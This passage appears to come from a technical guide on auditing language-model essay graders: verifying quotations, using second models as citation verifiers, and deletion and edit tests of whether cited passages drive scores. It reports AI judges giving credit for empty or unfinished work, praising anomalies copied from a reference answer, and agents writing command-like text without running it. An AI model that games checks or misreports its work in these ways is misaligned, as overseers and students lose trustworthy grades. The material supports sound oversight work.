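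Allowing long gaps between matched pieces makes this worse. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which uses language models to assess the novelty of research papers, matches quotations in pieces and counts the matched pieces as compact if no more than 300 tokens separate one from the next. That limit may suit a research paper, but 300 tokens could cover most of a 20-sentence essay.

Some passages occur more than once, as when a student opens and closes with the same slogan. A sentence number shows which copy the grader meant. Without one, the program should list every position, because anyone who later removes the cited passage will have to decide whether to remove every copy.

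If the grader reads an image of a scanned or handwritten essay and the program searches a transcript, a quotation may fail to match because of an error in the transcript. Models also tend to correct errors in text they copy, so a quotation may contain the correct spelling of a word that the student misspelled. This hardly matters for "supports claims with evidence", but it could remove the only evidence for a mark on spelling. The simplest arrangement is to transcribe the essay first, have a person correct the transcript against the image, and give the same transcript to the grader and the program.

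If an essay is in another language, the grader may quote its own English translation, and an exact search will fail on every quotation. The record should have separate fields for the original words and the translation. The program can check the original words, but checking the translation requires a second model or someone who reads both languages.

### Approximate matching

Many systems accept near matches so that a stray comma does not cause a rejection. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. We can convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

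similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

Suppose the grader quotes "The closure did reduce trade" and the source reads "The closure did not reduce trade". The quotation omits "not" and a space, which makes 4 edits in 32 characters. The similarity is 1 − 4/32 = 0.875, so a program that accepts any similarity above 0.85 would accept a quotation that means the opposite of its source.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that the grader quotes the sentence correctly, but the program searches a poor scan that reads "Tbe c1osure did n0t reduce tracle". The quotation and the scan differ by 5 edits in 33 characters, a similarity of 0.848. This is lower than the reversed quotation's score, so any threshold that accepts the bad scan also accepts the reversal. Changing an 8 per cent rise in takings to 80 per cent takes one edit in 42 characters and scores 0.976.

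Counting words instead of characters has the same weakness. Yeginbergen and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either, with a threshold of 0.7. The reversed quotation shares five of six distinct words with its source, so it scores 0.83 and passes. OpenNovelty accepts a quotation when its confidence score, which is based on matching tokens in sequence, exceeds 0.6. The reversed quotation would probably pass this check as well, because all its words appear in the source in the same order.

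Approximate matching is still useful for finding the passage that the grader probably meant, as in step 5 of the quotation check. The program can then show a person the quotation and the passage with the differences marked. It could also accept specific differences automatically, such as a missing comma, as long as those differences never involve a number or a negation.

### Letting the program copy the words

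The grader can return a sentence number instead of copying the text. If it returns "7", the program copies sentence 7 from the essay into the record, so the quotation cannot be altered, stitched together or invented.

When the grader gives only a sentence number and the program copies the text, some mistakes become harder to detect. If the grader returns 8 instead of 7, the program copies a real but irrelevant sentence, which passes every check. If the grader had to return both the number and the quotation, a mismatch would expose the error. Copying by number can also hide misreading. A grader that took "did not reduce trade" to mean the opposite might also misquote it, which would be a warning, but the program always copies the sentence correctly. Sentence numbers also depend on how the program divides the text, and a simple rule may break a sentence after "St." or inside "8.5".

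Asking the model for the sentence number and the first few words is a reasonable compromise. The program checks those words against the numbered sentence and copies the rest of it.

Constrained decoding is another way to guarantee genuine text. While the model writes a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage of the source. For example, if the source follows "The closure did" only with "not", the model has to write "not" even if it was about to write "reduce". Yeginbergen and colleagues compared this method with asking for exact quotations, and with a repair step that replaced a near match with the most similar passage in the source. They scored quotations by their overlap with reference passages, with a maximum score of 100.

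| Model and questions | Asked for exact quotations | Constrained decoding | Repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA (general knowledge) | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASQA | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ (biomedicine) | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |

Both methods helped in three of the four cases, often by a lot. In the fourth, guaranteeing genuine text made the quotations worse on this measure, because a model can copy text exactly from the wrong passage. The models also strongly favored early documents, with 81.8% of their BioASQ citations going to the first two of five. A grader with a similar bias would mostly cite the opening of an essay, and all of those quotations would pass the quotation check.

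Repairing quotations poses another risk in grading. The program would replace "The closure did reduce trade" with the student's actual sentence, even though the model had already based a claim on the misquotation. A program that repairs quotations should also keep the model's original wording.

### Asking again after a failure

When a quotation fails the check, a developer would naturally have the program request another. Suppose the grader gives the invented essay a 3 and cites the asthma figure, which is not in the essay. The program rejects the quotation and requests one that is. The grader returns sentence 7, which passes. The final record looks the same as if the grader had selected sentence 7 before scoring the essay, but the grader selected it after assigning the 3.

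Evidence found after an answer is written can be convincing. In experiments by Yeginbergen and colleagues, the highest quotation score on ASQA, 75.07, came from a method that writes the answer first and then searches the documents for sentences that resemble it. This search found better passages than the models did when they quoted as they wrote.

Retrying also hides how often the grader misquotes. If 20% of quotations fail on each attempt and the attempts are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, will still fail after three attempts. A report based on final records would then give a failure rate of 0.8%, even though 20% of first attempts failed.

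A safer rule is to discard the decision along with the failed quotation and grade that checklist item again, without showing the grader its earlier decision or score. Yeginbergen and colleagues do something like this with constrained decoding. If the model breaks the required format, it starts the whole answer again, up to three times, with a higher temperature each time. Any procedure should keep a record of every attempt.

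When the system in *OpenNovelty* finds that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but has no verified quotation to support this, the program automatically changes the verdict to "cannot refute". This at least makes the verdict depend on genuine evidence. In grading, though, a similar rule would take credit away from a student because the grader misquoted the essay, even if the essay contained plenty of support. It would be fairer to have a person review the item.

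### How often graders misquote

There appears to be no published rate of altered or invented quotations in LLM grading. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that their small models often produced quotations that differed from the source by a few tokens. But in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), models asked to quote web pages fabricated quotations too rarely for one of the planned comparisons. A school can't predict its own grader's rate from either finding, but it can measure that rate by running the quotation check on first attempts in its stored records.

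Figures on fake references are a poor guide too, because references are much harder to check than quotations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automatic verification of references agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The program could not distinguish works that don't exist from works its databases didn't cover. A quotation check avoids this problem because the whole source is available. Neither method can judge whether a real source supports the claim.

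The study then used a language model with web search to recheck the 31,980 references that the program had flagged as fabricated or unverifiable. It did not recheck the references that the program had accepted, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on the new collection. An auditor who reviews only failed quotations could make the same mistake, so some quotations that passed also need checking by hand.

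### Code, a language model and a person

A grading audit could copy how Walters and colleagues divide the work of checking. They had more than 30,000 replies to grade in a study of why models with web search give outdated answers. For example, after the footballer Bernardo Silva had moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid, they asked which club he plays for and whether his Wikipedia page supported a given answer.

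A program made every decision that needed no judgement. It required each quotation to be an exact substring of the archived page. It also compared each cited page with the reply's claim, even when the claim was false. If a reply gave Silva's old club and cited an old article naming that club, the citation would count as supported even though the answer was wrong.

Cases the program could not decide went to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the researchers call the marker. It came from a different model family than any of the models under test. The marker read the archived page without seeing the reply, and had to back every finding with an exact quotation from the page, which the program then verified. The marker could pass a citation but not reject one, so a person decided whenever it found a problem or its quotation failed the check.

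The researchers used the marker on a type of case only after its labels had matched human labels at least 90% of the time and it had passed nothing that a human had failed. For citation support, its labels matched on 30 of 31 cases. The researchers withheld a fixed 5% of cases from the marker and had a person regrade a random 10% of its passes without seeing its answer. The person agreed with the marker on 181 of 194. The human labels were also somewhat noisy, as the researchers matched their own first label on 28 of 31 cases when they labelled them a second time.

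The audit also found a systematic fault in 41 further cases about living people, where the marker tended to call accurate citations unsupported. This may be because biographies rarely state that their subject is alive. The fault did not affect the published rates, because only a human could assign an adverse label.

This arrangement suits a study in which unfaithful citations are rare and wrongly flagging a few citations would distort the results. False passes are a bigger risk for a school, because a wrongly accepted quotation can support a grade that nobody reviews. A school could use the same three stages but have people check a larger share of the passes.

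### Whether a genuine quotation supports the judgement

An exact quotation may give little support to the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models answered clinical questions and backed their claims with quotations. A program removed the quotations that weren't exact, and a language model judged whether the rest supported the claims. It found support for 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims on a strict standard and 87% on a lenient one. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 79% and 99.8%. A finding that "87% of quotations support the judgement" therefore means little without a definition of support.

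GPT-4.1 mini's long claims had support less often than its short ones. On the strict standard, 44% of its claims under 25 words had support, compared with 26% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5 mini showed no clear pattern by length. A long claim usually asserts several things, and one quotation may cover only some of them. A grader's reasons are easier to check if each makes a single point.

One automatic test of support is an entailment check, in which a model trained for the task classifies whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence 7 of the invented essay implies that takings rose in the next town, but not that they would rise in this one, so a rationale that credits the student with proof of a rise in this town would fail the check.

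But entailment covers only part of what support means in grading. "This claim has specific support" doesn't follow from sentence 7 without the warrant that links the two. The verifier therefore needs to check whether the passage contains what the grader takes it to contain, and whether that content satisfies the checklist item under the rubric. An entailment model can help with the first check, but the second needs a person or a more general model with access to the rubric.

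### Using a second model as the verifier

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight language models as citation verifiers. They took a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims, which gave 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. For each pair, every model decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, a total of 1,248 decisions per model.

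In one pair, the claim was that a Taylor series, which is used to approximate mathematical functions, is a finite sum. The cited page, from a calculus textbook, defines it as an infinite sum, so the page is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

Six models proposed labels to serve as the correct answers, and a person reviewed them all, deciding 378 cases where the models' labels differed. The main measure was F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of accepted citations that deserved acceptance) with recall (the share of deserving citations that the verifier accepted). Cost is relative to that of the cheapest verifier.

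| Verifier | F1, relevance | F1, support | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 30 |

The confidence intervals for support all overlap, so the benchmark does not show that any of the eight verifiers is better at judging support. More expensive verifiers were not reliably better.

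The verifiers rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as partial truths and understatements, and nearly all planted negations. So a model verifier would probably catch "The closure did reduce trade", which approximate matching accepts.

The verifiers were less good at recognising valid citations. When judging support, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of valid citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%, although their F1 scores were close. Leung and colleagues conclude that rejecting valid citations is the main error. This is true of the stricter verifiers, but three of the eight accepted more citations than were correctly labelled valid, so they must have wrongly accepted more than they wrongly rejected. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 71 citations and wrongly rejected about 21, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 12 and wrongly rejected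 about 54.

The difference matters more when most quotations are good, unlike in the benchmark, where only 18.4% of citations supported their claims. Suppose 900 of a school's 1,000 quotations support the grader's decisions. If GPT-OSS-120B made errors at the same rates as in the benchmark, it would flag about 98 of the 100 bad quotations and 423 good ones, so four out of five flags would be false. GPT-5.4-mini would raise about half as many flags but miss 14 of the bad quotations. Before using a verifier, a school should measure both error rates on its own essays.

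Some of the difficulty came from the wording of the relevance prompt, which also asked whether the page provided "supporting information" and so overlapped with the question about support. Models disagreed most about relevance when a page was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. On the 378 disputed decisions, no model that had helped propose the labels reliably agreed with the person who settled them.

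The benchmark is a single report with deliberate errors, and newer models may do better. It also concerns facts on web pages. Whether a quotation justifies a rubric decision is often more debatable, so verifiers may well agree with people less often on essays.

### Context and missing evidence

A quotation can be exact and pass a verifier but still mislead when taken out of context. Suppose a student writes, "Opponents say that closing the centre would kill the shops, but they offer no figures." A grader could quote "closing the centre would kill the shops" as evidence that the essay contradicts itself. Those words express the opponents' view, not the student's, but a verifier given only the quotation cannot detect this.

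Showing the verifier the whole sentence and the ones around it will catch most such cases. Showing it the whole essay catches more, but the verifier may approve a weak quotation because of better evidence elsewhere. One solution is to show it the whole essay but ask only about the quoted passage.

Evidence that the grader left out is harder to detect. In the invented example, sentences 7 and 12 support the score of 3. Suppose sentence 8 read, "The rise came mostly from a new supermarket outside the closed area." That would weaken the claim about trade considerably, but checking sentences 7 and 12 would not reveal the omission, because nothing is wrong with either quotation.

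To look for evidence that the grader omitted, a school can give a second model the essay and the checklist item without the grader's score or rationale. The second model lists the strongest passages for a higher decision and for a lower one, and the quotation check confirms that they are real. If the list includes an important passage that counts against the grader's decision and is missing from its rationale, a person should review the grade. The missing citation does not prove that the grader overlooked the passage, because it may have considered and dismissed it.

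### Credit for work that is not there

Language models sometimes assign scores that no evidence supports. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on tasks such as finding a fact online and saving it to a file. A language model judged the open-ended tasks. In pilot runs, this judge sometimes gave credit for empty or unfinished work, so the researchers added an audit.

Simple rules flagged 182 of 4,096 scores because they were positive despite little sign of activity, for example when the model had used no tools or saved no file. A second judge from a different model family then read the full log, the files, the rubric and the first judge's reasons. It found 143 of the 182 scores unsupported, and the researchers set those to zero.

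Most of them (86) went to models that had repeated the same steps until they ran out of room. In 20 cases, the model had written text that looked like a command without running it. One model wrote a line that appeared to save the correct answer to a file, and the judge gave it full credit although the file did not exist. The quotation would have passed a check against the log, because the line was there, so the program had to look for the file that the task required.

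Another 26 cases involved the rubric. In one, the task was to find unusual values in a table of places, and the model replied, "No anomalies are detected in the table." The judge praised it for correctly identifying two anomalies, both of which came from the reference answer in the judge's instructions. The same could happen in a school whose rubric includes a sample essay. To catch this error, the quotation check must search only the student's text, because a search of the whole prompt would accept quotations from the sample essay.

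People independently scored 100 runs sampled from all 4,096. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original scores differed from theirs by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores by 0.049. The audit therefore improved the scores, but the count of 143 may understate the problem because the rules covered only positive scores with suspicious signs. The audit could not catch credit given for plausible but wrong work, or zeros that should have been higher.

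### Judges who are asked whether the reasons are correct

One way to check a rationale is to show a judge all of it and ask whether its reasons are correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this on explanations of refused requests, where the right answer can be computed from exact rules.

In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed $100,000 and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision, so the model's explanation is not recourse-valid.

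Three language models rated 2,800 such explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were true, they gave a 4 or 5 to between 84% and 89% of the explanations. High ratings were often deserved, since most explanations named a reason that the rules had actually applied, but the ratings barely distinguished these explanations from the rest. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored 0.54 to 0.56 at identifying explanations with a true reason, and 0.56 to 0.62 at identifying recourse-valid ones.

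Two of the judges did much better when asked instead whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would reverse the decision. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. It would have been impossible to tell which judges to trust without the exact rules to check them against.

The finding about the first question is a warning for grading, because a verifier that approves almost every rationale provides very little information, even if most rationales are sound. A school can test for this by mixing some false reasons in with real ones and checking whether the false ones get lower ratings. The percentages don't apply to grading, because these judges were assessing explanations of formal rules, not opinions about essays.

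The problem of several sufficient reasons also arises with some rubrics. Suppose a rubric gave a 4 only to essays that support every claim and name their sources. A grader might explain the student's 3 by pointing to the unsupported claim about cleaner air. The student could then add a figure for air quality and still get a 3, because she had named no sources. This would not happen with the formula in the invented record, where raising the third item from 0 to 2 would be enough to raise the score to 4.

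Arunkumar also found that asking models for every applicable rule made their explanations recourse-valid more often. The rate rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 openly available models with the most room to improve. Asking a grader to list every unmet condition might help similarly, though the study did not test this.

Other parts of the study don't transfer to grading. A program made the decision and a language model explained it afterwards. A grader usually does both, so the study cannot show whether a grader's rationale reflects its own reasons. The question about changing the outcome also depends on a known rule. A school that calculates the score from checklist decisions can compute the effect of changing one, but if the grader gives a single overall score, the school has to change the essay and grade it again.

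## Removing or changing the cited passage and grading again

A cited passage can pass every check so far without having affected the score. To test this, an auditor can remove the passage from the graded text, run the same grader on the rest, and compare the scores. The necessity effect is the fall in score when the cited passages are removed, and the sufficiency gap is the fall when only the cited passages are kept.

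necessity effect = S(full text) − S(text without the cited passages)

sufficiency gap = S(full text) − S(cited passages alone)

S is the mean score over several runs, because a grader may score the same text differently each time. The results for the invented essay on closing a town centre to cars might look like this.

| Version of the essay | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full essay | 3.0 |
| Without sentences 7 and 12 (cited) | 2.1 |
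| Without two matched uncited sentences | 2.8 |
| Sentences 7 and 12 alone | 2.6 |

The necessity effect is 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9. Some of this drop may occur because the essay is two sentences shorter and perhaps less fluent, rather than because it lost evidence. As a matched control (third row), the auditor removes two uncited sentences of similar length and position, and the score falls by 0.2. Subtracting this leaves a net necessity effect of 0.7.

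The sufficiency gap is 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4, so the two sentences alone get most of the original score. This result also needs a control, in which two uncited sentences are graded alone. If they also scored 2.6, the grader would simply be scoring fragments leniently. If they scored 1.3, the cited pair would score 1.3 points higher than an ordinary pair.

If the score rests mainly on the cited passages, we would expect a large necessity effect and a small gap. If both are large, the passages matter but so does other material. If both are small, the passages would be enough to produce the score, but so would something else in the text. A small necessity effect with a large gap suggests that the passages did little.

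The lowest score is 1, so an essay that scores 3 can lose at most 2 points, and the test cannot detect a necessity effect in an essay that already scores 1.

When the grader cites a fault, deleting the cited passage should raise the score instead of lowering it. The invented record, for example, cites sentence 17 for its unsupported claim about cleaner air. Deleting that sentence leaves two main claims, both supported, so the score should rise to 4. Deleting sentences 7, 12 and 17 together would mix effects that raise the score with effects that lower it.

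If the model cites an omission, the auditor has to add what is missing. Adding "Monitors in the next town recorded 15 per cent less nitrogen dioxide" would supply the missing support, and the score should again rise to 4. The control is a neutral sentence of the same length, added in the same place.

### Measuring changes that the score hides

Both measures come from research on text classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer, for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They defined comprehensiveness as

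m(x) − m(x without r)

where m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer after reading text x, and r is the set of passages that the model offers as its rationale. If a model is 95% confident that a review is positive, and 60% confident after losing those passages, comprehensiveness is 0.35. Their companion measure, sufficiency, concerns whether the passages alone contain enough for the model to reach its decision.

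DeYoung and colleagues kept these measures separate from agreement with the passages people had marked, and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

A classifier's probability can fall by any amount, but a grader that prints whole numbers may print a 3 before and after the edit. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a measure that registers smaller changes. They work with models that answer questions about long documents and cite sentences by number, and they compare log probabilities:

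Prob-Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Prob-Hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

In this notation, r is a statement in the answer, C is the document and E is the set of cited sentences. Prob-Drop corresponds to the necessity effect, and Prob-Hold corresponds to the sufficiency gap with the sign reversed. A strongly negative Prob-Hold therefore means the cited sentences alone are not enough.

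In grading, r would be the score. Suppose the grader gives a 3 with probability 0.90 on the full essay and 0.84 on the essay without sentence 7. The printed score will usually be the same, but Prob-Drop is log(0.90/0.84), or 0.07. If the probability of a 3 is 0.42 when the grader is given only sentence 7, Prob-Hold is log(0.42/0.90), or −0.76. Their sum is −0.69, which means a 3 is half as likely on sentence 7 alone as on the essay without it.

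The probability of a 3 can fall because either a 2 or a 4 has become more likely, so an auditor should look at the probability of every score. If the remaining probability on the full essay is split evenly between 2 and 4, the expected score is 3.0. If removing sentence 7 leaves probabilities of 0.13 for a 2 and 0.03 for a 4, the expected score falls to 2.9.

Some vendors do not provide these probabilities. They are also of little use to an auditor when the grader reasons before scoring, because the reasoning may make the score almost certain before the grader outputs it. In either case, the auditor has to run the grader repeatedly and count how often it gives each score.

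Chuang and colleagues had their model propose ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest sum of Prob-Drop and Prob-Hold. This raised the average quality of the citations, as rated by GPT-4o, from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100, and further training on the chosen citations raised it to 79.1. So, at least in question answering, passages that affect a model's output tend to be ones that another model rates as good support.

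The researchers also had to stop the model from simply citing more text. The program rejected most sets longer than 384 tokens, and in training the researchers padded the shorter citations with random sentences from nearby. An audit of a grader faces the same problem. A grader that cites all 20 sentences of an essay has a sufficiency gap of zero and the largest possible necessity effect, so an audit report should also give the share of the text that the grader cited.

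### Deleting, replacing or reversing

An auditor can also change the cited passage without removing it. For sentence 7 of the invented essay, the options are as follows.

| Edit | Text in place of sentence 7 | What a fall in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The grader relied on the sentence, or the gap damaged the essay |
| Neutral replacement | "When the next town closed its high street to cars, the work took most of the spring." | The grader relied on what the sentence said about takings |
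| Reversal | "When the next town closed its high street to cars, shop takings fell by 8 per cent in a year." | The grader noticed that the figure now counts against the claim |

Deleting the cited passage is the easiest edit to automate, but it changes the essay the most. Replacing the passage with neutral text keeps the length and subject. Reversing its claim changes only one word and can reveal whether a grader gives credit for any sentence containing a percentage. But the reversal also makes the essay contradict itself, which may lower the score.

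*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows that either deleting or replacing passages can undermine an experiment on programs that judge whether a set of retrieved passages can answer a question. In one of its examples, a reader who wants to answer "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" needs a passage that names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another that gives his year of birth. If the experimenter deletes the second passage, a program can detect that the set is incomplete just by counting passages. On one dataset where the sets differed in size, counting alone identified the sufficient set 89% of the time.

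Replacing the passage with one about an award that the film won keeps the number of passages the same, but it can leave other clues. On another dataset, the replacements shared fewer words with the question than the originals, and a simple measure of word overlap identified the sufficient set 94% of the time. An essay grader could similarly lower a score because the new sentence is off topic.

A replacement can also be misleading. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had language models look for errors in generated answers. When they supplied a plausible but wrong source document of the same length as the right one, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An auditor can test whether a replacement is neutral by first substituting it for an uncited sentence. If the score falls there too, the replacement itself is causing the drop.

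A lower score after a reversal doesn't prove that the grader detected the reversal. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models reviewed answers, some of which relied on a clause no longer in force. When any criticism of such an answer counted as a detection, Qwen2.5 14B detected 62% of these answers and a Gemma model detected 76%. The rates fell to 33% and 24% when the criticism had to name the outdated clause and give the right reason. The models also flagged many of the matched correct answers.

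The grader's rationale for the edited essay is therefore worth reading. If the grader lowers the score after the reversal but objects only to the student's grammar, the edit probably did not work as intended. But judging reasons is also difficult. In the same study, a person and the scoring program agreed on only 35 of 50 replies.

### Redundant evidence

In the invented example, the mean score without sentences 7 and 12 is 2.1. If nothing else in the essay supported the student's claims, all three checklist decisions would be 0 and the scoring rule would give a 1. The score is higher because the grader now relies on sentence 15, "The traders' association in the next town counted 12 per cent more customers", which it quotes in the new rationale but had not cited before.

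Sentences 7 and 15 support the same claim, and further runs show what this does to the test.

| Sentences removed | Mean score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 7 and 15 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 and 12 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 7, 12 and 15 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The score depends on the grader having either sentence 7 or sentence 15, so removing only sentence 7 barely changes it. An auditor who ran only that test would conclude that the grader had ignored sentence 7. But sentence 7 may well have produced the original score, with the grader relying on sentence 15 only after sentence 7 was removed. A necessity effect near zero therefore does not show that a citation is unfaithful.

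The remedy is joint removal, in which the auditor removes whatever the grader has newly cited after each run and grades the essay again, until the grader finds no more support. The auditor also has to remove the same number of sentences from the control each time, because an essay missing six sentences may score badly regardless of their content.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* requires a fixed number of quotations for each trait, so any further evidence stays uncited. This makes redundant evidence more likely to mislead a test that removes only the cited passages. For an audit, it would be better to ask the model to list every passage that supports its decision.

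Testing every combination is impractical for most texts, since 20 sentences have more than a million possible subsets. ContextCite, a method that Chuang and colleagues used for comparison, repeatedly removes random parts of a document and estimates how much each part contributes. Some removals will take out sentences 7 and 15 together, revealing an effect that removing one sentence at a time would miss. The method needs many runs. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, its citations scored 64.3 after 32 removals per statement and 68.9 after 256.

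Two cited sentences may provide little evidence unless they are read together, as when one describes a survey and the next gives its result. Removing either sentence then lowers the score as much as removing both, so adding the two effects together counts the same evidence twice.

### Damaged and unusual texts

Deleting sentence 7 may make sentence 8 unclear. If sentence 8 begins "This rise", the phrase no longer refers to anything, and the grader may lower the score because the essay has become hard to follow. The matched control corrects for this only if the uncited sentences are as closely tied to their neighbours as the cited ones.

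Records in the style of *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* help the auditor choose a control, because the grader also names each paragraph's topic sentence. If a cited sentence is a topic sentence, the auditor can use another topic sentence as its control. The auditor can also repair sentence 8 in both versions before comparing them.

Scores on other criteria help show whether the edit had a specific effect. If removing sentences 7 and 12 lowers the score for "supports claims with evidence" by 0.9 and the score for "organisation" by 0.1, the effect was fairly specific. If both scores fall by 0.9, the auditor should suspect that the deletion made the whole essay worse, or that a halo effect carried a change in one score over to the other.

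The sufficiency test has a bigger problem, because the grader receives only two sentences instead of an essay. It may give them a 1 for being too short. It may also score them as an excerpt from an essay that is otherwise fine, which could explain a score as high as 2.6. Either way, the score reflects how the grader treats a kind of text it hardly ever receives.

A more natural test is to write a 20-sentence essay that makes the same claims without supporting any of them, and to grade it with and without sentences 7 and 12. Both versions look like student essays. This test takes longer to prepare, but the difference between the scores is much easier to interpret.

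The necessity effect measures how much the grader's score changed, but not how much it should have changed. Teachers can help estimate that by scoring some of the edited texts. If experienced teachers would also give the essay a 2 without sentences 7 and 12, a fall of 0.9 is about right. If they would give it a 1, the grader relies on the evidence but gives it too little weight.

### Editing essays to see what moves the score

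Researchers had already edited whole essays to find out what LLM graders respond to. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) made eight kinds of edit to essays by learners of English, each meant to change only one quality. They had GPT-4 Turbo correct errors or rewrite the language and used simple rules to introduce errors and shuffle sentences.

The table shows the average change in score (on a scale from 1 to 5) for 1,100 TOEFL essays. BERT is an older, much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on essays with human scores. GPT-4 Turbo had no such training and saw no scored examples.

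| Edit | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Misspell 30% of the words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Add subject-verb errors to half the sentences | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Swap 30% of the words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −0.80 |
| Make the language more complex | +0.42 | +0.66 |
| Make the language simpler | −0.69 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences in each paragraph | −0.01 | −0.24 |
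| Shuffle the sentences of the whole essay | −0.01 | −0.29 |

BERT agreed with human raters much better than GPT-4 Turbo did, with a kappa of 0.736 against 0.380. But its scores hardly changed when the researchers shuffled all the sentences in an essay, which a human rater would surely notice. BERT had learned to predict human scores from spelling, grammar and vocabulary, which usually go together with good organisation. This is the clearest case in the grading literature of a model that agrees with human raters without using the evidence the rubric calls for.

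Even GPT-4 Turbo lowered its score by only 0.29 points when the whole essay was out of order. Deleting two sentences disrupts an essay's structure far less, so lost coherence alone would probably not explain a necessity effect of 0.9 with a similar grader. Newer graders may be more sensitive, which is one more reason to run the control.

Wang and colleagues also compared the feedback that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, after giving its score, on the original and edited essays. Three annotators, who could not see the essays, judged from each pair of feedback texts whether the feedback reflected the edit. It did in every case where the edit had made the language more complex, and in 80% of cases with swapped words. It did in only 20% of cases where the whole essay had been shuffled, although shuffling did affect GPT-4 Turbo's scores. Students who read that feedback would often not have learned that the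 order of their sentences had lowered their marks.

Some edits had unintended side effects. In one example, a student's plan to open a store became "inaugurate my own boutique". A grader that gives this version a higher score may be responding to its vocabulary, or to a style that no learner would use. The researchers measured such side effects with seven statistics, including sentence length and the density of errors, and used a text-similarity model to compare the meanings of the original and edited versions. An auditor can check edited quotations in the same way.

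Wang and colleagues did not test changes to content, because changing what an essay argues also changes its language. Their study therefore lacks the most important edits for testing "supports claims with evidence". The models in the study are also old now, and the results have dated more than the method, which later researchers have applied to rubrics for chatbot answers.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

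*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) examined whether verdicts depend on the graded text at all. It used HealthBench, a set of conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. A criterion might require the chatbot to name a suitable second drug for high blood pressure and the correct starting dose. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 that marked each response pass or fail on each criterion.

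They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. Always predicting the more common verdict would often have been right, so the fairest measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passes and on fails, where chance is 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. It also did better than chance on a second set of rubrics, for research questions.

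This does not show that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher can predict, without seeing any answers, that most students will fail the last question of an exam, and the marker may still have read every answer. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this objection and ran two further experiments to address it.

In the first experiment, the researchers selected 500 conversations and one criterion for each. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs, and the judge evaluated the two responses in each pair separately. The experiment yielded 493 valid pairs.

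| Judge's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying response and failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the satisfying response and passed the violating one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the first row shows what a working judge should do. The judge passed 59% of the responses that Mistral-7B wrote to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so the content of the response made only a small difference.

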